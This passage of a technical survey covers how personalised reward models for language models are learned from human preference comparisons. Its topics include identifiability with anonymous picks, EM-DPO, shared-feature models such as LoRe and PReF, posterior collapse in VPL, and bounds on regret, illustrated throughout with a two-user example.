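Suppose a response has a reward of z for half the crowd and −z for the other half, and every alternative has a reward of 0. Against one alternative, the response is chosen 50% of the time whatever z is. Against two, it is chosen 33% of the time if z is 0, 37% if z is 1 and 43% if z is 2. With a third option, the share therefore depends on how strongly people disagree, and varying the features shows what they disagree about.

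The paper's title calls three-way choices a necessity, but the lemma covers only one pair per person. Linked pairs, meaning comparisons known to come from the same person, carry the same kind of information as three-way choices. If one person independently compares the response with an alternative twice, that person picks the response both times 25% of the time when z is 0 and 40% when z is 2. Under the theorem's other conditions, two linked pairs per person are enough to determine f. Single picks reveal the odd moments of the weights (the average, the average cube and so on), and linked picks add the even ones.

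Enough varied pairs from one person would determine that person's weights without data from anyone else, but Chidambaram and colleagues warn that the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, which is very large for a realistic reward model.

The independence condition is the most likely to fail in practice. It is reasonable when a company assigns prompts to paid labellers at random, but doubtful when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, because a lawyer and a teenager write different prompts and also want different answers. It also fails once the system starts to personalise, because the responses a user sees then depend on that user's tastes. Whether the theorem extends beyond rewards that are linear in known features is an open question.

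### Crowds made up of a few types

An older line of work does not use features. Its models have a fixed list of items and a few types of people, and each type has its own logit rewards. The question is whether anonymous data determine each type's rewards and share of the population.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) studied the case where people rank the items, and warned analysts to interpret the fitted parameters very carefully, because different parameters can fit the same data. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) gave a general limit, which implies that even complete rankings of every set of three items do not identify all mixtures of two types.

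Such exceptions may be rare, however. A model is generically identifiable if the parameters that can't be uniquely recovered form a set of measure zero, so that parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never fall in it. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) proved generic identifiability for two types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) then settled the long-open case of data with only pairwise choices in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*.

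| Each anonymous person supplies | Types | Items | What the data determine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pairwise pick | 2 | 5 or more | Almost every mixture | Zhang and colleagues |
| One pick from three | 2 | 4 or more | Almost every mixture | Zhang and colleagues |
| A ranking of all items | 2 | 4 or more | Almost every mixture | Zhang and colleagues |
| A ranking of up to three items | 2 or more | Any number | Not every mixture | *Structured Partial Orders* |
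| One pick from three, with varying known features | Any distribution | Not a fixed list | Every distribution that meets the conditions | Fox and colleagues |

Counting equations helps to explain the thresholds. With two types, five items give ten pairwise frequencies for nine unknowns, which are four free rewards for each type and the share of the first type. Four items give only six frequencies for seven unknowns. With slates of three, four items give eight equations for the seven unknowns, because there are four slates with two free frequencies each. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that there is only one for almost all parameter values, apart from swapping the names of the types.

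This is consistent with the lemma of Chidambaram and colleagues, because a crowd that divides exactly in half between opposite tastes belongs to the set of measure zero. But a crowd close to that set is still hard to recover. If the two crowds at the start of this section had split 51–49 in favour of the first-listed ranking, instead of 50–50, A would beat B 51% of the time in crowd 1 and 49% in crowd 2. An analyst would need nearly 7,000 picks between A and B to tell the crowds apart with 95% confidence. Five picks from the full slate would be enough to tell them apart 97% of the time, and two linked answers from one person would always be enough.

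The theorems cover only two types, but a real population may have more, and *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* lists that case as future work. The theorems also require the frequency of every comparison among the same few items, but most responses from a language model appear in only one or two comparisons. Features that connect different prompts help with this second problem.

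### Finding the types in practice

Chidambaram and colleagues use their analysis to build EM-DPO, an algorithm that trains one policy for each type of user without knowing any user's type. It starts with K copies of the reference policy, one for each type, and alternates between the two steps of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for data with hidden groups.

In the expectation step, the algorithm computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given the annotator's picks. In a population that is half Anas and half Bens, someone who picks A over B is an Ana with probability 0.88, which rises to 0.96 if the same person also picks A over C. In the maximisation step, the algorithm updates each type's share of the population and retrains each type's policy by DPO, weighting every annotator's picks by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type. The algorithm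 repeats the two steps, five times in the experiments.

The expectation step multiplies probabilities across all of an annotator's picks, so it uses any links between records. The data is fully anonymous in the sense of this section only when each annotator supplies one pick.

One experiment creates that situation with 990 phrases, each scored on five personality traits, and simulated users who each have one of three personalities. The first two personalities are exact opposites, and each makes up 30% of the population. Every user makes one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how accurately the best of the trained policies predicts each group's preferences.

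| Training method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, picks from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, picks from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way picks help the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remains far below what known types would give. For the third personality, a single DPO policy is more accurate than EM-DPO with three-way picks. For the first, a simpler clustering method has a larger reward margin (how strongly a policy favours the preferred response), 0.246 against 0.152. Chidambaram and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that EM-DPO with three-way picks performs best on both measures. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to identifiability, since a pick from three carries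 more information than a pick from two even for a single known user.

The other experiment uses opinion polls to simulate people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 training users answers 32 questions, each a choice between two answers. With 32 choices linked to each user, pairwise comparisons should be enough, and EM-DPO has larger reward margins than a single DPO policy in all four countries. Its accuracy is higher for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but lower for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). The two methods' average accuracy across the countries differs by less than half a percentage point.

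### When everyone must get the same policy

Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward when one policy has to serve everybody. Suppose a rule combines the types' rewards for a response into a single number. They prove that if the resulting ranking of responses must not depend on which of the equivalent reward functions the analyst uses, the rule has to be a weighted sum of the types' rewards, possibly with a constant added. Weighting people equally gives the average reward.

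The example of Ana and Ben shows why other rules fail. Ranking responses by the reward of the less satisfied user puts C first, because the lower of the two rewards is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1.4 for C. Adding 3 to all of Ana's rewards changes none of her choices, but the lower rewards become 0, 2 and 1.4, so B comes first. The average reward ranks C first in both cases.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead seek a policy that minimises the largest regret of any group. The theorem does not rule this out, because constants added to a reward cancel out of regret. Compared with ordinary DPO, their method reduces the largest group regret from 3.18 to 1.73 in the polling experiment and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment.

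Anonymous pairs do not generally reveal the average reward, though it may be the natural target. Suppose 70% of users prefer A to B by 1, and 30% prefer B to A by 4. A gets 52% of the picks although B has the higher average reward. A would also get 52% if all users preferred it by 0.07. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from such data, for any choice model in which pick probabilities change continuously with the reward difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for people who always pick the option they prefer.

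The proof treats each response as a separate item. If rewards are instead linear in known features, the two populations can in principle be told apart. When two responses differ in the same way as A and B, but only a tenth as much, the one that resembles A gets 48.8% of the picks in the divided population and 50.2% in the uniform one. This is because the logit curve is nearly straight for small differences, so the share follows the average reward. Telling these shares apart reliably takes more than 10,000 picks, and the method assumes that people follow the logit model closely even when they barely notice a difference.

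Information about annotators is a more practical remedy. Shirali and colleagues consider two amounts of it. The smaller requires only that each pick be paired with another by the same person. A model can then learn how often one person would give the same answer to the same question twice. If everyone had the same probability p of picking response a, people would pick it both times with probability p². Any excess over p² is the variance between people, and adding it to DPO's objective gives an approximate correction. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the ones with the highest average reward.

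The larger amount of data, a pick from every type of user on every pair, allows an exact method that keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. When users pick independently, the odds that they all pick a rather than all pick b are the product of their individual odds. Under the logit model, that product is the exponential of the sum of their reward differences, so the unanimous picks depend only on the total reward. Ana and Ben agree on A versus C in 41% of cases, and when they agree, they pick C 69% of the time. This matches the sum of their reward differences, which is 0.8 in favour of C.

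Discarding the pairs on which types disagree wastes a lot of data. If every type is evenly divided on a pair, all three of three types agree 25% of the time, and all ten of ten types agree 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree in order to converge to the right policy.

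They tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3-8B on real prompts and responses, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO policy's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. These figures don't account for the extra labelling the method requires. The simulation resampled each pair until the three types agreed, and real labellers would have had to make several times as many picks.

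They suggest instead fitting a separate reward function for each type, averaging the functions, and relabelling the data with the average. This uses every pick and converges to the right policy, but it requires training and storing several reward models. So even a developer who wants one policy for everybody has a reason to learn individual rewards first.

### From the crowd to one user

The Borda count result and the work on average rewards concern the response a whole population should get, so they matter to Ana only if she has to share a policy with Ben. The identification theorems describe the population in more detail, but they do not show which part of it Ana belongs to.

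Suppose an analyst has learned from anonymous picks that the population is half Anas and half Bens. When a new user arrives, the system's best choice with no other information is C, which gives either type a regret of 0.6. If the system first offers the user a choice between A and B, then returns the one they pick, the expected regret falls to 0.24. Knowledge of the crowd makes that one pick more useful because it leaves only two possible sets of weights. But the pick helps only if the system links it to the user it is about to answer. The EM-DPO experiments do not test this step, since they score each group with whichever policy turns out to suit it best.

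Even without user labels, knowing the crowd's preferences can help individuals if the system shows several responses and lets each person choose. In crowd 1, offering A and C gives everyone their favourite, and in crowd 2 the right two to offer are B and C. The system can tell which crowd it has from anonymous choices among all three responses, but not from anonymous choices between two.

Sorting people into types is also limited because tastes probably vary continuously, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge. A user with weights (1, 1) gets rewards of 1, 1 and 1.4 from A, B and C, so they like C best. A system that can only treat this user as an Ana or a Ben will return A or B, with a regret of 0.4, however many labelled picks the user makes.

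## How do models share data across users, and which parts can be recovered?

Enough labelled choices from one user determine that user's rewards, but real users supply very few. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, note that standard reward models often train on thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, has far fewer per person. After Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, dropped the least active participants and set aside half of each remaining person's data for testing, they had an average of 3.84 comparisons per user for training.

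Four comparisons are too few to fit a separate neural network for each user. The usual remedy is to assume that people's tastes have something in common, learn the common part from everyone's data, and learn only a few numbers for each person. A crude way to do this is to sort people into types. Newer models give each user their own mixture of types.

### Shared features, personal weights

The factor model gives user i the reward

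Rᵢ(x, a) = wᵢ · φ(x, a) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ φⱼ(x, a),

where φ(x, a) lists the response's J features and wᵢ lists the user's weights. Ana's and Ben's rewards have this form, but here the analyst doesn't know the features in advance. A neural network has to learn them, by turning a prompt and a response into J numbers.

Three groups proposed this design at about the same time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) call it a reward-feature model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, for low-rank reward modelling, and Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF.

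Fitting starts from comparisons labelled by user. If user i picked a over b, the logit model gives that pick a probability that depends on wᵢ · [φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)]. LoRe chooses the features and everyone's weights together, to minimise

Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵢ · [φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)])),

where nᵢ is the number of comparisons from user i, and the inner sum runs over those comparisons. Dividing by nᵢ gives every user the same influence. At each training step, a pick by Ana moves her weights towards the features of the response she picked. It also changes the feature network, so that the features she cares about come out higher for that response. Ben's picks move only his own weights, but they change the same network.

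The model multiplies two unknowns, so the fitting problem has many local optima, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied a lot with the random starting point. They therefore start from a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and a 1 or 0 for the user's pick. A singular value decomposition finds the J patterns that best reproduce the table, and these supply the starting features and weights. Maximum likelihood then refines both, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

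The table is useful only if several users judge the same pair. If every pair had a single judge and nothing linked one pair's features to another's, any weights would fit the data. Users in PRISM don't judge the same pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues added simulated judgements until each prompt had 50 judgements.

LoRe doesn't need different users to compare the same texts. In the experiments, Bose and colleagues take a fixed list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each response, and learn only a linear map from that list to the features. Comparisons of quite different texts therefore all help estimate the same map. But 643 training users with an average of 3.84 comparisons each make about 2,470 comparisons in total, and the map has 4,096 unknown numbers for each feature. The comparisons alone can't determine the map, so the result also depends on which of the many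 maps that fit is found by the training procedure.

Adding a new user is much easier. The analyst freezes the features and fits only the new user's J weights, which is ordinary logistic regression, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. J can be small. With 40 answers from each new user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little benefit from using more than six features.

User labels seem to matter before this last step too, when the features are learned. Using simulated users, Barreto and colleagues trained a standard reward model on pooled choices and then refitted its final layer to each new user. The refitted model predicted choices no better than the unadjusted one. A reward function fitted to the pooled choices of equal numbers of Anas and Bens scores A and B equally, so preserving the features that distinguish A from B does little to improve the fit.

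### Re-mixing the features

Suppose the feature network has learned two features, brevity (f₁) and formality (f₂). If we replace them with f₁ + f₂ and f₂, and change Ana's weights from (2, 0) to (2, −2), her reward is still 2(f₁ + f₂) − 2f₂ = 2f₁. Ben's weights stay at (0, 2), so his reward is still 2f₂.

| | Original features | Re-mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Response B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
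| Response C | (0.7, 0.7) | (1.4, 0.7) |
| Ana's weights | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Ben's weights | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Ana's rewards for A, B, C | 2, 0, 1.4 | 2, 0, 1.4 |
| Ben's rewards for A, B, C | 0, 2, 1.4 | 0, 2, 1.4 |

No user's choice, from a slate of any size, could distinguish the two columns. The same is true for any invertible J × J matrix R, because features Rφ with weights (Rᵀ)⁻¹w give the same rewards as φ with w. Shenfeld and colleagues point this out for PReF. R has J² entries, so with six features, even unlimited data would leave 36 numbers undetermined.

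The product of the features and the weights is therefore identifiable, but the features and weights are never separately identifiable. Re-mixing preserves the set of reward functions that the features can produce together. It also preserves the number of features needed, provided the users' weights cover all the directions. If a third user's weights are the average of Ana's and Ben's, they remain the average under every mixture.

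The individual weights are harder to interpret. After re-mixing, Ana has a weight of −2 on formality, even though she values formal and informal responses equally when they are equally brief. Re-mixing also changes the distances between users. A user with weights (2, 2) is equally far from Ana and Ben in the original features, but closer to Ana in the re-mixed ones. A program that groups users by their weights could therefore group them differently. Comparing users by their rewards on a fixed set of responses avoids this problem.

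Editing a feature is even riskier. Suppose a developer decides that formality should not count and sets everyone's second weight to zero. With the original features, this does not change Ana's rewards. With the re-mixed features, her weights become (2, 0) and her rewards become 2, 2 and 2.8, so the system gives her C instead of A.

The data support only the claim that people's criteria lie somewhere in the space the learned features span, though Barreto and colleagues suggest that each feature can be read as a criterion people use to express their preferences. To interpret that space, Shenfeld and colleagues took its principal components, the directions along which the responses vary most, and asked GPT-4 to name each one from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to attributes they had built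 into their simulated users. This is encouraging, but principal components are just one conventional way to mix the features, and a different collection of responses could give different components. A language model could also find a name for f₁ + f₂, such as "polished brevity", so a plausible name is weak evidence that anyone uses a direction as a criterion.

In LoRe, different weights can describe the same rewards, even though the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, like shares of a person's taste. Suppose Ana's reward is 2f₁ and Ben's is 2f₂. If these are the two basis rewards, Ana's weights are (1, 0) and Ben's are (0, 1). If the basis rewards are instead 3f₁ − f₂ and 3f₂ − f₁, the weights become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), but Ana's and Ben's rewards stay the same.

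Naming the features in advance would remove this freedom, because the analyst could no longer re-mix them. But the model would then miss any taste that nobody named.

Re-mixing the features does not affect the rewards when data is unlimited, but it can when data is short, because PReF's fit for a new user penalises the squared size of the weights, which depends on the mixture. Suppose a new user has made one choice, C over B. The penalised fit sets the weights proportional to C's features minus B's. In the original features, this difference is (0.7, −0.3), so the rewards are proportional to 0.70 for A, −0.30 for B and 0.28 for C, and the selector returns A. If the network had instead learned f₁ + f₂ and half of f₂, the difference would be (0.4, −0.15), the rewards would be proportional to 0.40 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.51 for C, and the selector would return C. The two networks fit the training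 data equally well. A penalty based on how the training users' weights vary would avoid this discrepancy, because it would change with the mixture.

### What the guarantees cover

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on prediction. They consider m raters drawn from a population, each of whom judges n pairs. The training loss is the average prediction error on those judgements, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the true loss is the same average over the whole population. For any one model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

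(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V/n + U))], with g = ln(2/δ).

Here V is the variance of the loss within one user, averaged over users, and U is the variance of the average loss across users. Collecting more judgements from the same raters shrinks V/n but doesn't change U, so the bound never reaches zero for a fixed number of raters. As the number of raters m grows, the bound falls roughly as 1/√m.

With V = 0.04, U = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 100 raters making 100 judgements each give a bound of 0.043. Unlimited judgements from the same raters would lower it only to 0.042, whereas collecting the same total of 10,000 judgements from 10,000 raters, one each, lowers it to 0.006. Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of judgements, the bound is lowest with as many raters as possible.

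Their second result compares the true loss of the model that training selects with that of the best model available. It has the same form, except that g becomes ln(2Q/δ), where Q measures how many meaningfully different models training could choose from. Q enters only through its logarithm, so training can use a flexible model. However, a model with separate weights for every user gets more flexible as the population grows, so adding users who each judge only one pair does not necessarily help. Barreto and colleagues sample raters with replacement, so the same person can be drawn repeatedly and accumulate a record of choices. Both results concern the loss in predicting choices, and neither implies that training recovers particular features, which re-mixing rules out.

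PReF's own guarantee is narrower. It gives a region that contains a new user's true weights with high probability, assuming the features are already known and correct. The evidence for LoRe is experimental.

An earlier line of work asks how far sharing reduces the data each user must supply. Park and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, studied both shared representations with a personal linear layer on top and clusters of users who share a reward function. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, drop the assumption that users differ only in a final linear layer. They start from an existing reward model whose parameters form a d₁ × d₂ matrix, and give user i the matrix

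Θᵢ = Θ₀ + BWᵢ,

where Θ₀ is the starting matrix. The matrix B has d₁ rows and k columns and is common to everyone, and Wᵢ has k rows and d₂ columns and belongs to user i. Since k is small, B picks out a few directions in which the model may change, and Wᵢ sets how far it changes for that user.

B and Wᵢ can be re-mixed just as features and weights can, so Liu and colleagues do not try to recover B itself. They prove that training approximately recovers the space its columns span. From this they bound the gap in expected reward between the best policy for user i and the one their method returns, which guards against errors in the estimated reward by assuming the worst case within a margin. With N users and n comparisons each, the gap is at most a constant times

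√[ k(d₁ + Nd₂)L/(Nnν) + (kd₂ + log(N/δ))/n + (1/ν)√(T/N) + bᵢ ],

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L = log(Nn/δ). The part of the first term that contains d₁ is the cost of learning the shared directions, and it shrinks as users join because everyone contributes to it. The second term is the cost of learning Wᵢ from user i's own comparisons, and more users don't reduce it.

The remaining symbols describe how well k directions fit the population. T is the total variation in users' true parameters that the k directions fail to capture, and bᵢ is user i's part of that misfit. Collecting more comparisons reduces neither. Liu and colleagues also bound the gap averaged over users, and that bound does not include bᵢ, so a user with unusual tastes can still get persistently poor results even when the average guarantee is good.

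The symbol ν measures how strongly the population uses the least-used of the k directions. It is the square of the k-th singular value of the matrix that collects all users' differences from the starting model, divided by N. Liu and colleagues read a large ν as a sign that users are alike. But for Ana and Ben, starting from zero weights with k = 2, ν is 2, and if Ben had Ana's weights it would be 0 and the bound would be useless.

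The number of comparisons needed from each user grows as follows, ignoring ν, logarithms and the accuracy factor. The example uses d₁ = 1,000, d₂ = 10, k = 5 and N = 100.

| Approach | Comparisons per user, in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fit all parameters separately | d₁d₂ | 10,000 |
| Separate low-rank changes | k(d₁ + d₂) | 5,050 |
| Shared B, as in Liu and colleagues | kd₁/N + kd₂ | 100 |
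| Shared B, unlimited users | kd₂ | 50 |

The method of Park and colleagues needs kd₁/N + k, because each user has only k personal numbers. All these quantities are multiplied by a factor that depends on the desired accuracy. Liu and colleagues give this factor as 1/ε for a gap of ε, but their bound on the gap is a square root, which implies a factor of 1/ε².

In the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, the method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 73.25% for the best competing method. The experiment used only the five most active labellers, so it hardly tests the claim that learning the shared part takes less data from each user as more users join.

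### Models that ignore the user

Other models replace the list of weights with a vector that a neural network computes for each user. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, an encoder takes a user's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution over this vector, z. A decoder then computes a reward from the prompt, the response and a sample of z. Training raises the probability of the user's choices while penalizing the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution shared by all users.

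The encoder can bring its penalty down to zero by returning the standard normal distribution for every user. The vector z is then pure noise, and the decoder learns to ignore it. The model ends up with a single reward function for everyone, which is easy to miss because it still looks personalised. Researchers who work on similar models of images and text call this posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026) report it in preference learning in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and believe they are the first to do so. They say it happens because a few noisy comparisons of long texts are hard to compress into a useful code, and because the decoder can predict many choices from the prompt and response alone.

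Their remedy starts from a simple observation. For each user they invent an opposite, who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. When VPL works on an easy dataset, the encoder gives the opposite user a mean code of about −μ where the real user has μ, and gives both the same variance. When it collapses, it gives both the same code. Kim and Kim therefore add a term to the loss,

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)),

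where μ′ is the opposite user's mean code. The term is 1 if the two codes point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A companion term keeps the variances alike. They also pass the code through a further transformation that allows distributions more complex than the normal, while keeping the information that reverses under a swap apart from the information that does not. A last component lets the decoder rely more on the code when it carries a clear signal. They call the whole method SPL.

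The table shows accuracy in predicting choices, with the share of active units in brackets. A unit is one coordinate of the code, and it counts as active if its mean varies noticeably across users. Each simulated user chooses according to GPT-4's scores on one criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness.

| Criteria and model size | One reward for all | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria, 3 billion parameters | 62.3% | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) |
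| Two criteria, 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| Four criteria, 3 billion | 57.1% | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| Four criteria, 8 billion | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

With four criteria, VPL had no active units at any of the three penalty strengths that Kim and Kim tried, and it predicted choices no better than a single reward function for all users. SPL gained four to five percentage points. With two criteria, VPL's codes varied a good deal between users but still added almost nothing to accuracy. Because an active code can carry information that doesn't help predict choices, a better check is to compare the model's accuracy with that of a single reward function, or to give the decoder another user's code and see whether its predictions get worse.

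Other experiments suggest that such models make poor use of the information they have about a user. Bose and colleagues tested VPL alongside PAL, a method that scores a response by its distance from a point representing the user's ideal. New users' codes hardly changed under either method as the users supplied more comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues found that VPL did no better with 20 answers from a new user than with 10.

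A factor model has no encoder that could collapse, because it fits each user's weights directly to that user's picks. A bad initialization can still leave the weights uninformative, which is one reason Shenfeld and colleagues initialize their model so carefully. SPL doesn't give the code's coordinates a meaning. They can still be re-mixed, because rotating every mean code leaves cos(μ, μ′) unchanged.

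### When more users do not help

As more users join, each needs to contribute fewer comparisons for the model to learn the shared part. But *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that in one setting, no number of users can make up for having very few comparisons per person.

They use the ideal-point model, in which each response is a point x in d-dimensional space, each user has an ideal point u, and the user prefers whichever response is closer to it. Everyone measures distance in the same way, by

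distance² = (x − u)ᵀM(x − u),

where M is an unknown d × d matrix that sets, for example, how much a step in formality counts compared with a step in brevity. The aim is to learn M from the whole crowd. Wang and colleagues are generous to the analyst and suppose that each comparison of x with x′ reveals the exact difference between the two squared distances. That difference equals

xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ + (x − x′) · v, with v = −2Mu,

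so it is linear in the unknowns. There are d(d + 1)/2 of them in M, and each user adds the d numbers in v.

Earlier work had shown that K users can learn M together if each makes on the order of d + d²/K comparisons. For d = 100, that is 10,100 for a single user and 110 each for a thousand users. Wang and colleagues show that no number of users can remove the d term, because if each user makes d comparisons or fewer and the responses are in general position, every possible M fits the data perfectly.

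This is because changing each user's unknown ideal point can offset any error in M. Suppose responses differ only in length, so d = 1 and M is a single number. A user whose ideal length is 2 compares responses of lengths 1 and 2. If M = 1, the squared distances weighted by M are 1 and 0, and the difference is 1. If M = 3 and the ideal length is 1.67, they are 1.33 and 0.33, and the difference is again 1. Adding another user adds a comparison but also another unknown ideal point, so M remains undetermined. A second comparison by the same user, say of lengths 2 and 3, would determine both M and the ideal length. Ordinary picks carry less information than exact differences, so in this example they can't determine M from one comparison per user either.

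Wang and colleagues also describe a case where a few comparisons per user can be enough to recover M. In this case, responses fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways, even when the full space has many dimensions. If a group varies in r ways, slightly more than r comparisons from each user can be enough to learn how people measure distance within that group. With enough suitable groups, the analyst can combine what was learned from each to recover all of M.

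The theorem allows each user to have any ideal point, but an analyst who assigns questions at random also knows that large groups given different questions will probably have similar average ideal points. Suppose some users compare lengths 1 and 2, and others compare lengths 2 and 3, once each. If M = 1 and the average ideal length is 2 in both groups, the average differences are 1 and −1. To fit these with M = 3, the first group's average ideal length would have to be 1.67 and the second group's 2.33. Random assignment makes such a gap very unlikely in large groups, so the analyst can recover M from the averages. This relies on the same independence between tastes and questions as the theorem on anonymous three-way picks, and it works less neatly for ordinary picks than for exact differences.

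A similar count applies to the factor model, where each user has J unknown weights. If Ana supplies exact log-odds for two pairs, almost any two features will fit them, because she has two weights to adjust. Only a third pair, whose log-odds don't follow from the other two, can show that the features are wrong. So if the weights can take any value, each user has to supply at least J + 1 comparisons before the crowd can constrain the features, and many more if each comparison yields a single noisy pick. PRISM has 3.84 comparisons per user, so by this count it could constrain about two features. LoRe's restriction on the weights helps somewhat, because restricted weights can't compensate as much for wrong features.

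Recruiting as many raters as possible is good advice only if each rater gives enough judgements. One judgement from each of 10,000 raters gives the smallest value of Barreto and colleagues' bound for a given model, but a factor model with free weights can fit all of those judgements with almost any features. A model with six features needs at least seven judgements per rater, and more if the judgements are noisy. Once each rater has given enough, new raters are more useful than further judgements from the same ones.

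## How large a gap, and what support, make the learned choice match the user's best response?

A model trained on a few comparisons per user will get most rewards somewhat wrong, however good its shared features are. These errors often do no harm, because the selector only has to rank the user's best response first. A user's reward gap is the difference in reward between their best response and the next best. Ana's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 0 and 1.4, so her gap is 0.6.

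If every estimated reward is less than 0.3 from the true one, the estimate for A is above 1.7 and the estimates for B and C are below it, so the selector returns A. Kang proves the general rule: the selector is right whenever every error is smaller than half the reward gap. Let R be Ana's true reward function, a her best response and Δ the gap, and suppose an estimate Q puts another response b first. Then Q(b) ≥ Q(a), although R(a) ≥ R(b) + Δ. Together these give

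[Q(b) − R(b)] + [R(a) − Q(a)] ≥ Δ,

so at least one of the two errors is Δ/2 or more.

No higher threshold would work, because errors of exactly 0.3 can make A and C tie at 1.7. But larger errors are often harmless, as with the earlier estimate of 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

Ana picks A over C 65% of the time, so if we only need to learn which of the two she prefers, about 30 repeats of that comparison will put A ahead with 95% probability. Training a personalised model is harder because it must choose correctly for every user and prompt while it is still learning the features.

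### Two conditions on the candidate truths

Kang's guarantee concerns a class of candidate truths, which the learner searches for the best fit. The class must contain the truth and meet two conditions, which Kang labels C1 and C2. The number of users is finite.

C1 requires the class to be compact and continuous on the support. The parameters of the feature network and the users' weights must come from bounded sets that include their own boundaries. Small changes in the parameters must produce small changes in the features, and a user's reward must vary continuously between neighbouring responses. To put this in symbols, measure the distance between two centred reward functions by their largest disagreement,

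‖Q − R‖ = sup |Qᵢ(x, a) − Rᵢ(x, a)|,

over all users i, prompts x and responses a in the support. C1 makes the set of candidate reward functions compact under this distance. So for any distance, however small, a finite list of candidates comes within that distance of all the others. C1 also keeps every reward within some range from −B to B. Models with bounded weights and ordinary neural networks satisfy it.

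C2 requires one minimum gap for the whole class. There must be a number Δ > 0 such that, for every candidate R and almost every user and prompt,

Rᵢ(x, a\*) − sup Rᵢ(x, a) ≥ Δ,

where a\* is the user's best supported response under R and the supremum runs over all other supported responses.

Suppose a class contains two possible truths. Ana's weights are (2, 0) in both, while Ben's are (0, 2) in the first and (1, 1) in the second. Ben's rewards for A, B and C are then 0, 2 and 1.4 in the first, a gap of 0.6, and 1, 1 and 1.4 in the second, a gap of 0.4. The class satisfies C2 with Δ = 0.4. If we add a third possible truth in which Ben's weights are (0.6, 1.4), he likes B and C equally there, and C2 fails for the whole class. It fails even if Ben's actual weights are (0, 2) or (1, 1), which do leave a gap.

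### Why regret has a floor

If two possible true reward functions lead to selectors that disagree on a positive share of user-prompt pairs, then by the half-gap rule the functions must be at least Δ/2 apart. A compact class cannot contain infinitely many functions that are all at least Δ/2 from each other. So only finitely many selectors are possible, even if the class contains infinitely many possible true reward functions.

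With finitely many selectors, there is a smallest share of cases, δ, on which two different selectors disagree. Each disagreement with the best selector adds at least Δ of regret, so average regret is either exactly zero or at least Δδ. In the class of two truths, suppose Ana and Ben arrive equally often with the same prompt. The selectors disagree only about Ben, so δ is 0.5 and the floor, Δδ, is 0.2. The floor can be far lower in a realistic class, since two selectors that disagree on one case in a million would reduce it to a millionth of Δ.

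Kang's Lemma F.1 links regret to the loss gap, the amount by which a wrong candidate's expected loss exceeds the truth's when the slates come from the reference policy. By the lemma, for any regret level ε₀ > 0, there is a γ > 0 such that every candidate with regret of at least ε₀ has a loss gap of at least γ.

The proof is by contradiction. The pairs of true and candidate rewards with regret of at least ε₀ form a compact set, and the loss gap is continuous on it, so some pair has the smallest loss gap. If that gap were zero, the candidate would match the true rewards everywhere on the support, by the recovery result for labelled choices. Its regret would then be zero rather than at least ε₀, so the smallest gap must be positive.

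The lemma guarantees that γ is positive but doesn't give its size. For Ben's two possible weight vectors, γ is about 0.06 if the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often and users choose between two responses.

### What the offline theorem promises

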